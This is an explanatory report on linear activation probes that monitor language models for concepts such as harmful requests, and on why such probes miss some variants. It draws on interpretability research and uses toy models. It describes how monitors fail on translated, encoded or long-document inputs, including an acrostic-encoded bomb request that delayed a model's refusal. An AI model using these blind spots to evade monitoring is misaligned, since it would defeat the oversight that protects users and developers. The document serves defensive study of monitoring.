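# Monitoring probes that detect only some variants of a safety-relevant concept

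## What is a monitoring probe, and what does it mean for one to miss a variant?

A monitoring probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and flags signs of a particular concept. This is usually something a developer wants to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Probes take very little compute to run, and large developers now use them on live traffic. A request keeps its meaning when someone translates it, misspells it or buries it in a long document, but a probe that detects it in one form may miss it in another. One possible explanation is that the model represents each form separately at first and combines them only later, so a probe may pick up some forms and not others.

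The examples below use a probe that detects whether a user is asking a medical question, because a harmless concept is enough to explain how probes work.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list for every token by mixing in information from the earlier text. An activation is the list, or vector, that one layer computes for one token. The activation for the word "fever" therefore also contains information about the words before it. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a 20-token message produces 1,600 activations, each containing thousands of numbers.

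Linear probes rest on an assumption about these vectors, namely that a concept has a direction: a line in activation space along which the concept's presence moves the activation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, describe such structure as often approximately linear for certain concepts, which is a fair statement of how far the assumption goes. Given a direction, the probe is one line of arithmetic:

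score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and b is a constant offset. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard way to learn the weights, which is to train a logistic regression classifier on one layer's activations, using a labelled dataset. To build a probe for medical questions, a developer runs the language model on some messages that ask medical questions and some that don't, and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, to reduce a penalty. The penalty is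 −log(p) for a medical question that the probe rates at p, and −log(1 − p) for any other message. For a medical question, the penalty is about 0.1 if the probe rates it at 0.9 and 2.3 if the probe rates it at 0.1.

The choice of layer and training examples matters a good deal. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Their training messages came from another model, GPT-4o, and the first batch relied so heavily on particular words that a probe could have learned those words instead of the concept. So they had GPT-4o generate situations first and then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation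 Re-use*, likewise rewrote some of their roughly 70,000 training prompts into other languages and ciphers. These steps show that developers know a probe depends on the forms in its training set.

### The mean-difference probe

The simplest linear probe doesn't need an optimiser. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) describes computing w by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. Each new message's score is then the product w·h.

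Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Medical questions average (3, 1) and other messages average (1, 1), so w = (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages is (2, 1), where w·h = 4, so an offset of b = −4 puts the dividing line in the middle. A new message with activation (2.5, 7) scores 5 − 4 = 1, or 0.73 after the sigmoid. The 7 doesn't affect the score, however unusual it is, because both averages have the same second number, which makes its weight zero. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the same kind of probe without an offset and draws the line at w·h = 0, which would label both averages in this example as medical.

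Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed this mean-difference probe, which they call mass-mean probing, to address a weakness in logistic regression. Suppose true and false statements differ along one direction, but the statements also vary in an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps slightly with it. Logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce interference from that feature, so they no longer line up with the direction of truth. The mean-difference direction does not tilt in this way. In their tests, the two methods classified about equally well, but the mean-difference direction had more causal influence on the model's outputs.

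### From tokens to a message

A probe produces a score for every token, but the developer wants one decision per message. Pooling reduces these scores to a single score for the message. Common choices are the last token's score, the mean over all tokens, and the maximum.

How a probe combines its token scores hardly matters for a short question but can change the result for a long text. If a medical question has 12 tokens that each score 3, the mean and maximum are both 3, or 0.95 after the sigmoid. If the same question appears in a document of 3,000 tokens, where all the other tokens score −2, the maximum is still 3, but the mean drops to −1.98, or 0.12 after the sigmoid. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes around a maximum to avoid this dilution. A probe that reads only the last token gives −2 for the same document, unless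 the model's layers have carried information about the question forward to that token.

Taking the maximum has its own weakness. A single token with an unusually high score can flag a harmless document, and this is more likely in longer documents because they have more tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore smoothed the token scores before taking the maximum. They used a moving average that adds half the current token's score to half the previous average, so a single token scoring 1 among zeros raises the average to only 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875.

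Published results differ on which pooling method works best. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the plain mean did almost as well as the best method, and the last token consistently did badly. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the mean did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, while the last token worked well once they had appended a question asking whether the text was harmful. Much of this difference probably comes from the concepts being detected. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, whereas a dangerous request can be a sentence or two in a long prompt.

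### Why developers use probes

The alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computing bill. A probe avoids nearly all of this expense because it reuses the model's activations, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as intermediate results that the model normally uses once and then discards. The only added computation is the multiplication by w. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts that at hundreds of thousands of operations per token, even for a probe that reads every layer, compared with billions for a small separate classifier. A probe can also interrupt an answer halfway through, because the score for each token is ready as soon as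 the model has processed it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic for cyber-related content and sends what it flags to a separate classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have new activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while it is being generated.

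### Thresholds and measures of success

A probe flags a message when the message's score is above a set threshold. Suppose three medical questions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three other messages score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags two of the three medical questions and raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, and the probe still flags the same two medical questions. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 instead catches the third medical question but keeps the false alarm.

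AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probe ranks examples, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The six messages make nine pairs of one medical question and one other message. The medical questions at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all three other messages, and the one at 0.4 scores above two, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

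Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate comes closer to what an operator needs. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 10 of 1,000 harmless messages score above it, a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 43 of 100 positive messages also score above it, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is 43%. McKenzie and colleagues report this figure for their best probe on their test sets, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tested. The false-alarm rate has to be low because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. On a million harmless messages a day, even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms.

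A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at low false-alarm rates, so on its own it is a poor reason to trust a monitor. Imagine 100 harmless messages, five of which score above every positive example, while the other 95 score below every one. Each positive beats 95 of the 100, so the AUROC is 0.95. Yet a threshold that lets only one harmless message through sits above all the positives, so recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is zero. Real monitors show milder versions of this, and occasionally the full one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text. It reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. On another benchmark, which measures whether an AI agent follows instructions planted in its data, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none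 of 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. That result is only suggestive, because Gao had required at least 40 positive cases in advance.

A probe's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. If the rate is 5% per message and a harmless conversation gives the probe ten independent chances to go wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, as Gao calculates.

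### Variants, and how an average can hide a miss

A variant is one form in which a concept appears, such as a language, an encoding, a format or a phrasing. The medical probe might meet the same question in these four:

- in English: "How much water should I drink when I have a fever?"
- in Swahili: "Ninapaswa kunywa maji kiasi gani nikiwa na homa?"
- in text-message spelling: "hw much water shud i drink w a fever"
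- inside a long document: the English sentence, word for word, in the middle of a 3,000-token travel diary.

A person who reads both languages would classify all four as medical questions. The probe misses a variant when its recall on that variant, at the threshold in use, is far below its recall on the others. A single missed Swahili question would not show this, since every probe misses some positives. Recall is also not enough without the false alarm rate, because a probe that flagged every Swahili message, including questions about watering a cactus, would have perfect recall in Swahili but be useless for identifying medical questions.

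A miss also doesn't show why the probe failed. Suppose Swahili medical questions all score 0.3 and other Swahili messages all score 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches none of the medical questions, even though the probe separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 within Swahili. Recall would also be zero if the probe ranked Swahili messages at random and scored them all below 0.5. The two failures need different fixes, but we can't distinguish them by counting flagged messages.

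The larger practical trouble is that a miss may never show up in the results, because evaluations so often report a single figure for everything together. Suppose medical questions reach the probe in these proportions:

| Variant | Share of medical questions | Recall | Contribution to overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 90% | 81.0 points |
| Text-message spelling | 5% | 85% | 4.3 points |
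| Long document | 3% | 80% | 2.4 points |
| Swahili | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |

The probe misses nine in ten Swahili questions, but its overall recall is still about 88%. Recall would be about 89% if the probe worked as well in Swahili as in English, and a slightly different sample of English messages could also produce a difference that small.

An overall false-alarm rate can also conceal a much higher rate in one group. If Swahili makes up 2% of harmless traffic, an overall rate of 1% is compatible with 0.6% on everything else and about 20% in Swahili. Gao points out that limiting the average false-alarm rate does not keep the worst group's rate under that limit. A developer could instead require every group to stay under the limit, but this requires enough data from each group. Gao did not claim such control because several groups in the agent benchmark had too few examples to calibrate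 and evaluate separately.

The number of harmless examples needed to set a threshold has a simple lower bound. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α only if none of the m examples came from the top-scoring fraction α of harmless messages, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident of staying under a 5% limit, the developer needs 59 harmless examples, the figure Gao gives. For a 1% limit, the same formula gives 299. Each new variant needs its own set of harmless examples, plus positive examples to measure recall. Finding about 300 harmless messages is easy in English but harder in Swahili text-message spelling.

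## Do models represent one concept through separate units and then merge them?

If a model represents the variants of a concept separately and then merges them, it must have units (neurons or learned features) that each respond to one variant, and these must feed a unit that responds to all the variants. Researchers have found this arrangement directly in the weights of an image model. The evidence for language models is newer and less direct, and it mostly suggests that variants share some units but not others.

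### Union over cases in an image model

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) named the pattern "unioning over cases". They were studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog.

Edges are the simplest example. The network's first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a certain angle only when a particular side is dark. They almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so if one responds when the left side is dark, its partner responds when the right side is dark. A "complex Gabor" unit in the next layer has positive weights from both partners and responds to the edge whichever side is dark.

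Detecting an edge between two pixels, regardless of which one is brighter, requires separate units whose outputs are then merged. Let 0 be dark and 1 be bright. One filter computes the right pixel minus the left, another computes the left minus the right, and each replaces a negative result with zero, as InceptionV1's neurons do. The pair (0, 1) gives 1 from the first filter and 0 from the second, and (1, 0) gives the reverse. Adding the two outputs gives 1 for either edge and 0 when the pixels match. A single filter of this kind can't compute that sum directly from the pixels. To respond to both edges but stay at zero when both pixels are dark, it would need a positive weight on each pixel, and then it would also respond when both are bright.

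InceptionV1 follows the same pattern for dog heads, but over more layers. It has two mirrored pathways spanning three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other through negative weights, which sharpens the contrast. Later units have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head in either orientation. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, since a network could also detect dogs from eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

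They could check the details because a connection between two units in InceptionV1 is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. Activity in the earlier unit at a given position raises the later unit's activity if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. For units that detect a head joined to a neck, the weights from the head detectors are positive only on the side where the head belongs. At the merging step, the positive weights for the two orientations spread out from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point for both.

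The merged units don't depend entirely on the two pathways. Olah and colleagues noted that parts of a head also influence the merged units more directly, without going through the left- and right-facing units. They had not yet tested their account by editing the weights, for example to remove a pathway, so it rested on the structure they saw.

### Harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models are much larger, and for years many researchers believed that their neurons combined too many unrelated functions to be worth interpreting individually. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked around this by training a substitute for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute is a dictionary of 30 million features, which are learned units that are usually inactive and often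 respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers compute which features are active and how strongly each one drives the others. They then suppress or add some of those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

When a user plainly asks for bomb-making instructions, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, activate general harmful-request and refusal features, and the model begins its refusal.

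To see whether other harms follow the same route, Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and traced its inputs backwards, using estimates of how features influence one another across all prompts. Many of the features they reached respond to one particular harm, such as backdoors in the context of hacking. These specific features are active mostly on text like the web pages and documents used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The general features are active mostly in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Many specific features therefore feed a few dozen general ones, as the left- and right-facing pathways feed the dog-head detectors.

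The cases in this circuit are different kinds of harm rather than variants of one request. The finding is therefore more relevant to whether a probe that detects weapons requests would also detect hacking requests than to whether it would detect a weapons request in Swahili.

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues tested an encoded variant of a harmful request. They hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four unrelated words, then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and started to answer before it broke off and refused. They found that separate groups of features had each contributed letters to the output, and that nothing inside the model represented the whole word until the model had written it. Even then, the two features that most plausibly represent harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their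 highest activation on the unencoded request.

The researchers traced the gap to the intermediate stage, where features for bombs and for a how-to request were active, but the feature for making a bomb, which normally combines the two, was not. When they switched on one feature for making a bomb at the word "bomb", at ten times its natural strength, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Switching on general features for the word "bomb" raised the chance of a refusal to at most 6%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the general unit depends on a specific one, because the researchers changed the specific unit and the general one became active, but it comes from one prompt on one model.

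### Does fine-tuning do the merging?

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate harms during pretraining, and that fine-tuning, which teaches it to behave as an assistant, then connects them to general harmful-request features. If they are right, safety training creates the merging step for harm, and that step would probably work best for the kinds of request included in the training.

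Their main evidence is that dictionaries trained on pretraining text alone held very few refusal features. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a dictionary learns features for things in its own training text. Ordinary web pages contain few refusals, so such a dictionary would hold few refusal features regardless of how the model's wiring formed. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be more direct. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison neuron by neuron on open models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have backdoors or other planted behaviours. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. That fits the suggestion, although these models had learned bad behaviour, not refusals.

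Models also don't seem to merge the separate units into a single one. Lindsey and colleagues ran 200 varied harmful prompts from a public benchmark and ranked features by their average influence on the response. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused, and these fell into several loose groups by meaning. They take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than one linear classifier. Another study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, describes a refusal feature with a narrower role. It is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, and it interferes with the model's selection of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when harmful intent precedes the question. A developer may not find a single unit that represents all harmful requests, even late in the model.

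### How much do languages share?

Lindsey and colleagues measured feature sharing between languages more systematically. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph, they recorded which features were active anywhere in the text. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the two versions activate the same features and 0 if they have none in common.

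Suppose that, at one layer, an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features, 50 of which they share. The overlap is the intersection divided by the union, which is 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each paragraph's features are shared. An unrelated French paragraph will also share some features with the English one, because some features respond to things that almost any text contains. If it activates 100 features and shares 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Lindsey and colleagues used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, and only overlap above that baseline is evidence that the model represents the meaning in a common form.

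They found that features in the first and last layers are highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers are more often common to several. This is roughly what one would expect if the early layers turn words into concepts and the late layers turn concepts back into words. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. How much merging has happened by the time a probe reads the activations therefore depends on the probe's layer, which is why this report later discusses choice of layer as a remedy.

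The measure is coarse because a feature active on one word counts as much as one active throughout the paragraph, and a feature can be active without affecting the answer. In one task, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active in all three versions, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified graph for every version.

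Interventions give better evidence that the model uses the same mechanism in each language. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "opposite" and substituted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for size with features for temperature, again from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the early features that track the language changed the language of the answer. The synonym features needed about four times their natural activation to change the answer, although this figure was similar for all three languages.

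Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. The shared features for saying "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their counterparts in other languages, which depend more on extra features for producing a word in a particular language. This evidence is about how the model produces words, so it doesn't show that the model understands a French question less well than an English one.

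### How far these findings reach

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The method also relies on a replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly and copies its attention patterns without explaining them. Attention moves information between tokens, and one of the most important steps in the French version of the "opposite of small" task seems to depend on it. The method would largely miss a circuit that merges variants by changing where the model attends.

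Dictionaries can also show separate units where the model has none. Dictionary training sometimes splits one concept into two features, such as an English version and a French version, even though both contribute to the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the sharing they measured as a lower bound. This limits the support for the idea that probes fail because of separate units, since some of the separation in the early and late layers could come from the dictionary.

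Models have a great deal of French and Chinese text to learn from, so a high overlap between those languages and English doesn't guarantee the same for Swahili. Training on several languages also doesn't automatically merge their representations. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Geva (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on made-up languages. The models formed either one representation for all the languages or a separate one for each, depending on how strongly the facts in the data correlated with the language that expressed them and how easy it was to tell the languages apart. Facts learned in one language carried over to another only when the representations were unified. However, small models trained on invented languages are very different from a production system.

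In real models, sharing is a matter of degree. Marxer (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, examined how five families of open models make present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The study used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which components change the result. Models used more similar attention heads for languages that mark person and number on the verb than for languages that don't conjugate. English marks agreement only weakly ("she walks" but "they walk"), and it was closer to the conjugating languages in exactly those contexts where the verb has to change. Marxer concludes that models reuse partly shared structure across languages instead of building a separate solution for each. Verb agreement is very different from harmful intent, but the English result is a warning that the amount of sharing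 can change from sentence to sentence within one language, and a single figure for "English and Swahili" would miss this variation.

### Are the units single neurons?

All the Claude 3.5 Haiku results describe features from a trained dictionary. If the model's own neurons have clear functions, researchers can look for separate and merged units in the model itself, without the risk that the dictionary created them. A neuron in a language model is a unit inside a layer that produces one number for each token. It adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the token's activation.

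The argument against treating individual neurons as concepts goes back to work on InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic because the inputs are unrelated, unlike those of a dog-head unit, which all belong to one concept. They also found a clean car detector whose output appeared to spread across neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They explained this as superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same ones. Much of the field then turned to dictionary learning to separate the concepts.

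In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the superposition explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The explanation rested on a circuit that Cammarata and Olah had found in 2019. No later unit recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, as one would have to if the network had been storing it there. Cammarata now attributes InceptionV1's muddled late layers to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The dog-head pathways don't depend on the superposition explanation, so its withdrawal doesn't affect them.

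Each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata treats these figures as rough because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, such as whether to lump together closely related idioms in two languages. That last distinction matters for monitoring. A neuron that responds to an idiom in both languages is a merged unit, and two neurons that respond to it in one language each are separate units, yet all three could count as having one job. We therefore can't infer from a high share of single-job poles how many variants each one covers.

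Cammarata also describes how a unit can cover several variants without a merging step. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" as well, and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Such a neuron adds variants one at a time, so it could cover the common phrasings of a concept but miss a rare one, even if no separate unit exists for the rare one. Whether variants have separate units can also depend on model size. Across versions of the improved InceptionV1 that differed 300-fold in size, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. Lindsey and colleagues, however, saw more sharing between languages in the larger of their two models. These findings are compatible if larger models divide concepts more finely but depend less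 on the language that expresses them.

Other recent work mostly supports the return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using dictionary features, and introduced a method for tracing circuits through neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output in another Qwen model. Most neurons had a single function or one clearly dominant function, though some were polysemantic.

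What a neuron adds to the activation can be simpler than what sets it off. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the writer of the Gospel of John. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, though the inputs are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This neuron could mislead anyone who looks for merged units by their inputs alone, because its two inputs share only a word.

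These results don't show that each concept has its own neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, holding the rise in error at the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A concept as broad as a harmful request probably involves many neurons too, and some may respond to only a few of its variants.

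## How would separate units make a probe miss some variants?

If a model uses one set of neurons for harmful requests in English and another for harmful requests in Swahili, a probe trained on English may put no weight on what the Swahili neurons add to the activation. A toy model shows how this would work, and how much the problem shrinks once the language model merges the variants into one set of neurons. The toy model's numbers are made up and don't estimate how often real monitors fail.

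### The toy model

Suppose harmful requests come in three variants: English, French and Swahili. Each variant has its own unit, which adds to the activation along its own direction (u1 for English, u2 for French and u3 for Swahili). These directions have length 1 and are orthogonal, so the dot product of any two is zero. Harmless messages activate none of the units, and their activations average zero. Noise adds a separate random number to every message's activation in each direction, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

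A developer trains a mean-difference probe on equal numbers of English and French requests, with no Swahili, and then divides w by its length. This doesn't change how the probe ranks messages, but it makes the scores of harmless messages also follow a standard normal distribution. NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* gives 2.326 as the value that 1% of such scores exceed, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages.

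Let s be the average score of a variant's harmful requests, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Recall is then Φ(s − 2.33). This is the equal-variance model, which *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* (Irwin and Hautus, 2015) describes as perhaps the most common one for diagnostic tests. The AUROC is the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless message. The difference between their scores has a mean of s and, because both scores are noisy, a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) includes a short proof. All the results below come from these two formulas, calculated with unrounded values.

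### Case A: before merging

Before merging, a request in variant i has an average activation of 6u_i. Half of the training requests are in English and half in French, so together they average 3u1 + 3u2. Harmless messages average zero, so w is (3, 3, 0) in the coordinates u1, u2 and u3. Dividing w by its length, √18 ≈ 4.24, gives (0.71, 0.71, 0).

English and French requests each score 6 × 0.71 = 4.24, which gives a recall of Φ(1.92), or 97%. The Swahili signal is exactly as strong as the English one, but the probe has no weight in its direction, so Swahili requests score 6 × 0 = 0, the same as harmless messages. The probe flags 1% of them, and its AUROC on Swahili is 0.5, no better than guessing.

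If Swahili makes up 5% of harmful requests, overall recall is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 1% = 92%. The AUROC is Φ(4.24/1.41) = 0.999 for English and French and 0.5 for Swahili, so the overall AUROC is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.97. Both overall figures hide the probe's failure on Swahili, just as overall recall hid the miss in the medical-question example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes the same problem in medicine and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

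### Case B: after merging

Now suppose a later unit responds to all three variants and adds to the activation along a merged direction m, orthogonal to the other three. The separate units' contributions can remain, because a transformer layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. The activation for a request in variant i then averages 3u_i + 4m. This vector has length 5, compared with 6 in Case A, so any improvement doesn't come from a stronger signal.

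The training requests average 1.5u1 + 1.5u2 + 4m, which has length √(1.5² + 1.5² + 4²) = √20.5 = 4.53. An English request scores (3 × 1.5 + 4 × 4)/4.53 = 4.53, which gives a recall of Φ(2.20) = 99%. A Swahili request has no component along the English or French direction, so it scores (4 × 4)/4.53 = 3.53, which gives a recall of Φ(1.21) = 89%.

Merging therefore lets the probe catch most of the Swahili requests, but a gap of ten percentage points remains even though all three variants activate the merged unit equally. In the training data, the English and French directions indicate harm as well as m does, so the probe uses all of them. A probe that used only m would give every variant a score of 4 and catch 95% of each. It would do better on Swahili and slightly worse on everything in the training set.

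### Case C: partial merging

A variant can also activate the merged unit only weakly, as the encoded bomb request did with the general harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose Swahili requests average 3u3 + 2.5m, while English and French stay the same as in Case B. The probe doesn't change, and the average score for Swahili requests is (2.5 × 4)/4.53 = 2.21, just under the threshold. Their recall is Φ(−0.12) = 45%, although the AUROC is still Φ(2.21/1.41) = 0.94.

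### Transfer depends on the angle between directions

The three cases differ mainly in how closely the Swahili direction lines up with the probe's. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a probe that learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes and then has to classify blue ones. If the scores are roughly normal, its error rate on blue shapes is about

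Φ(−‖u‖α / 2σ)

Here ‖u‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the noise along the probe's direction, and α is the cosine of the angle between the red and blue shape directions. α is 1 if the directions are identical. If they are orthogonal, α is 0 and the probe is wrong half the time, and if α is negative, the probe does worse than guessing.

This formula assumes a threshold at the midpoint between the two blue averages, so it leaves out any loss from keeping the original threshold. Finding that midpoint in practice requires labelled blue examples. The table applies the formula to the Swahili requests in the toy model, next to the results at the original threshold.

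| Swahili requests | Cosine with the probe | Average score | Recall at 2.33 | AUROC | Error rate at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, before merging | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Case B, after merging | 0.71 | 3.53 | 89% | 0.99 | 4% |
| Case C, partial merging | 0.57 | 2.21 | 45% | 0.94 | 13% |

In Case C, moving the threshold reduces the misses from 55% to 13%, but the probe then also flags 13% of harmless Swahili messages.

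The theory also predicts that, under some conditions, the directions become better aligned in deeper layers, and Yang and colleagues saw this in small image networks. If language models behave similarly, a probe on an early layer would be closer to Case A, and a probe on a later layer would be closer to Case B.

Some evidence suggests that angles matter in real language models too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false statements in several domains and tested each probe on the other domains. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more explained 98%. Some of this close fit is built in, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test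 data. The result still suggests that an ordinary cosine can mislead when noise differs between directions, whereas the toy model has equal noise in every direction.

### Why training doesn't cover an absent variant

The mean-difference probe in Case A ignores u3 because the two training averages don't differ along u3. Logistic regression also ignores u3, but for a different reason. Each training step changes w by adding or subtracting multiples of the training activations, so w can't move in a direction that none of them contains. *Direction Matters* (2020) makes this point for linear regression, and the same reasoning applies to logistic regression.

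In practice, noise puts a little of every direction into the training data, but training still discourages weight on u3, because that weight only adds noise to the scores of English requests. If the developer put equal weight on all three directions in Case A, English requests would score 6/√3 = 3.46 and their recall would fall from 97% to 87%. The training set contains no Swahili requests to offset that loss.

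Real probes also have many more weights than training examples. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, for instance, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts, and the activations in one of their models had 3,584 numbers. When a problem has more dimensions than examples and one direction separates the classes, infinitely many directions do. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that only some of these work well on new data. Without a penalty on the weights, gradient training tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, but only on the training examples.

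Testing on held-out data won't reveal that a probe misses some variants if the data contain only the variants in the training set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that models with equally strong held-out results can behave very differently once deployed. Similarly, two probes could perform equally well in English and French but very differently in Swahili.

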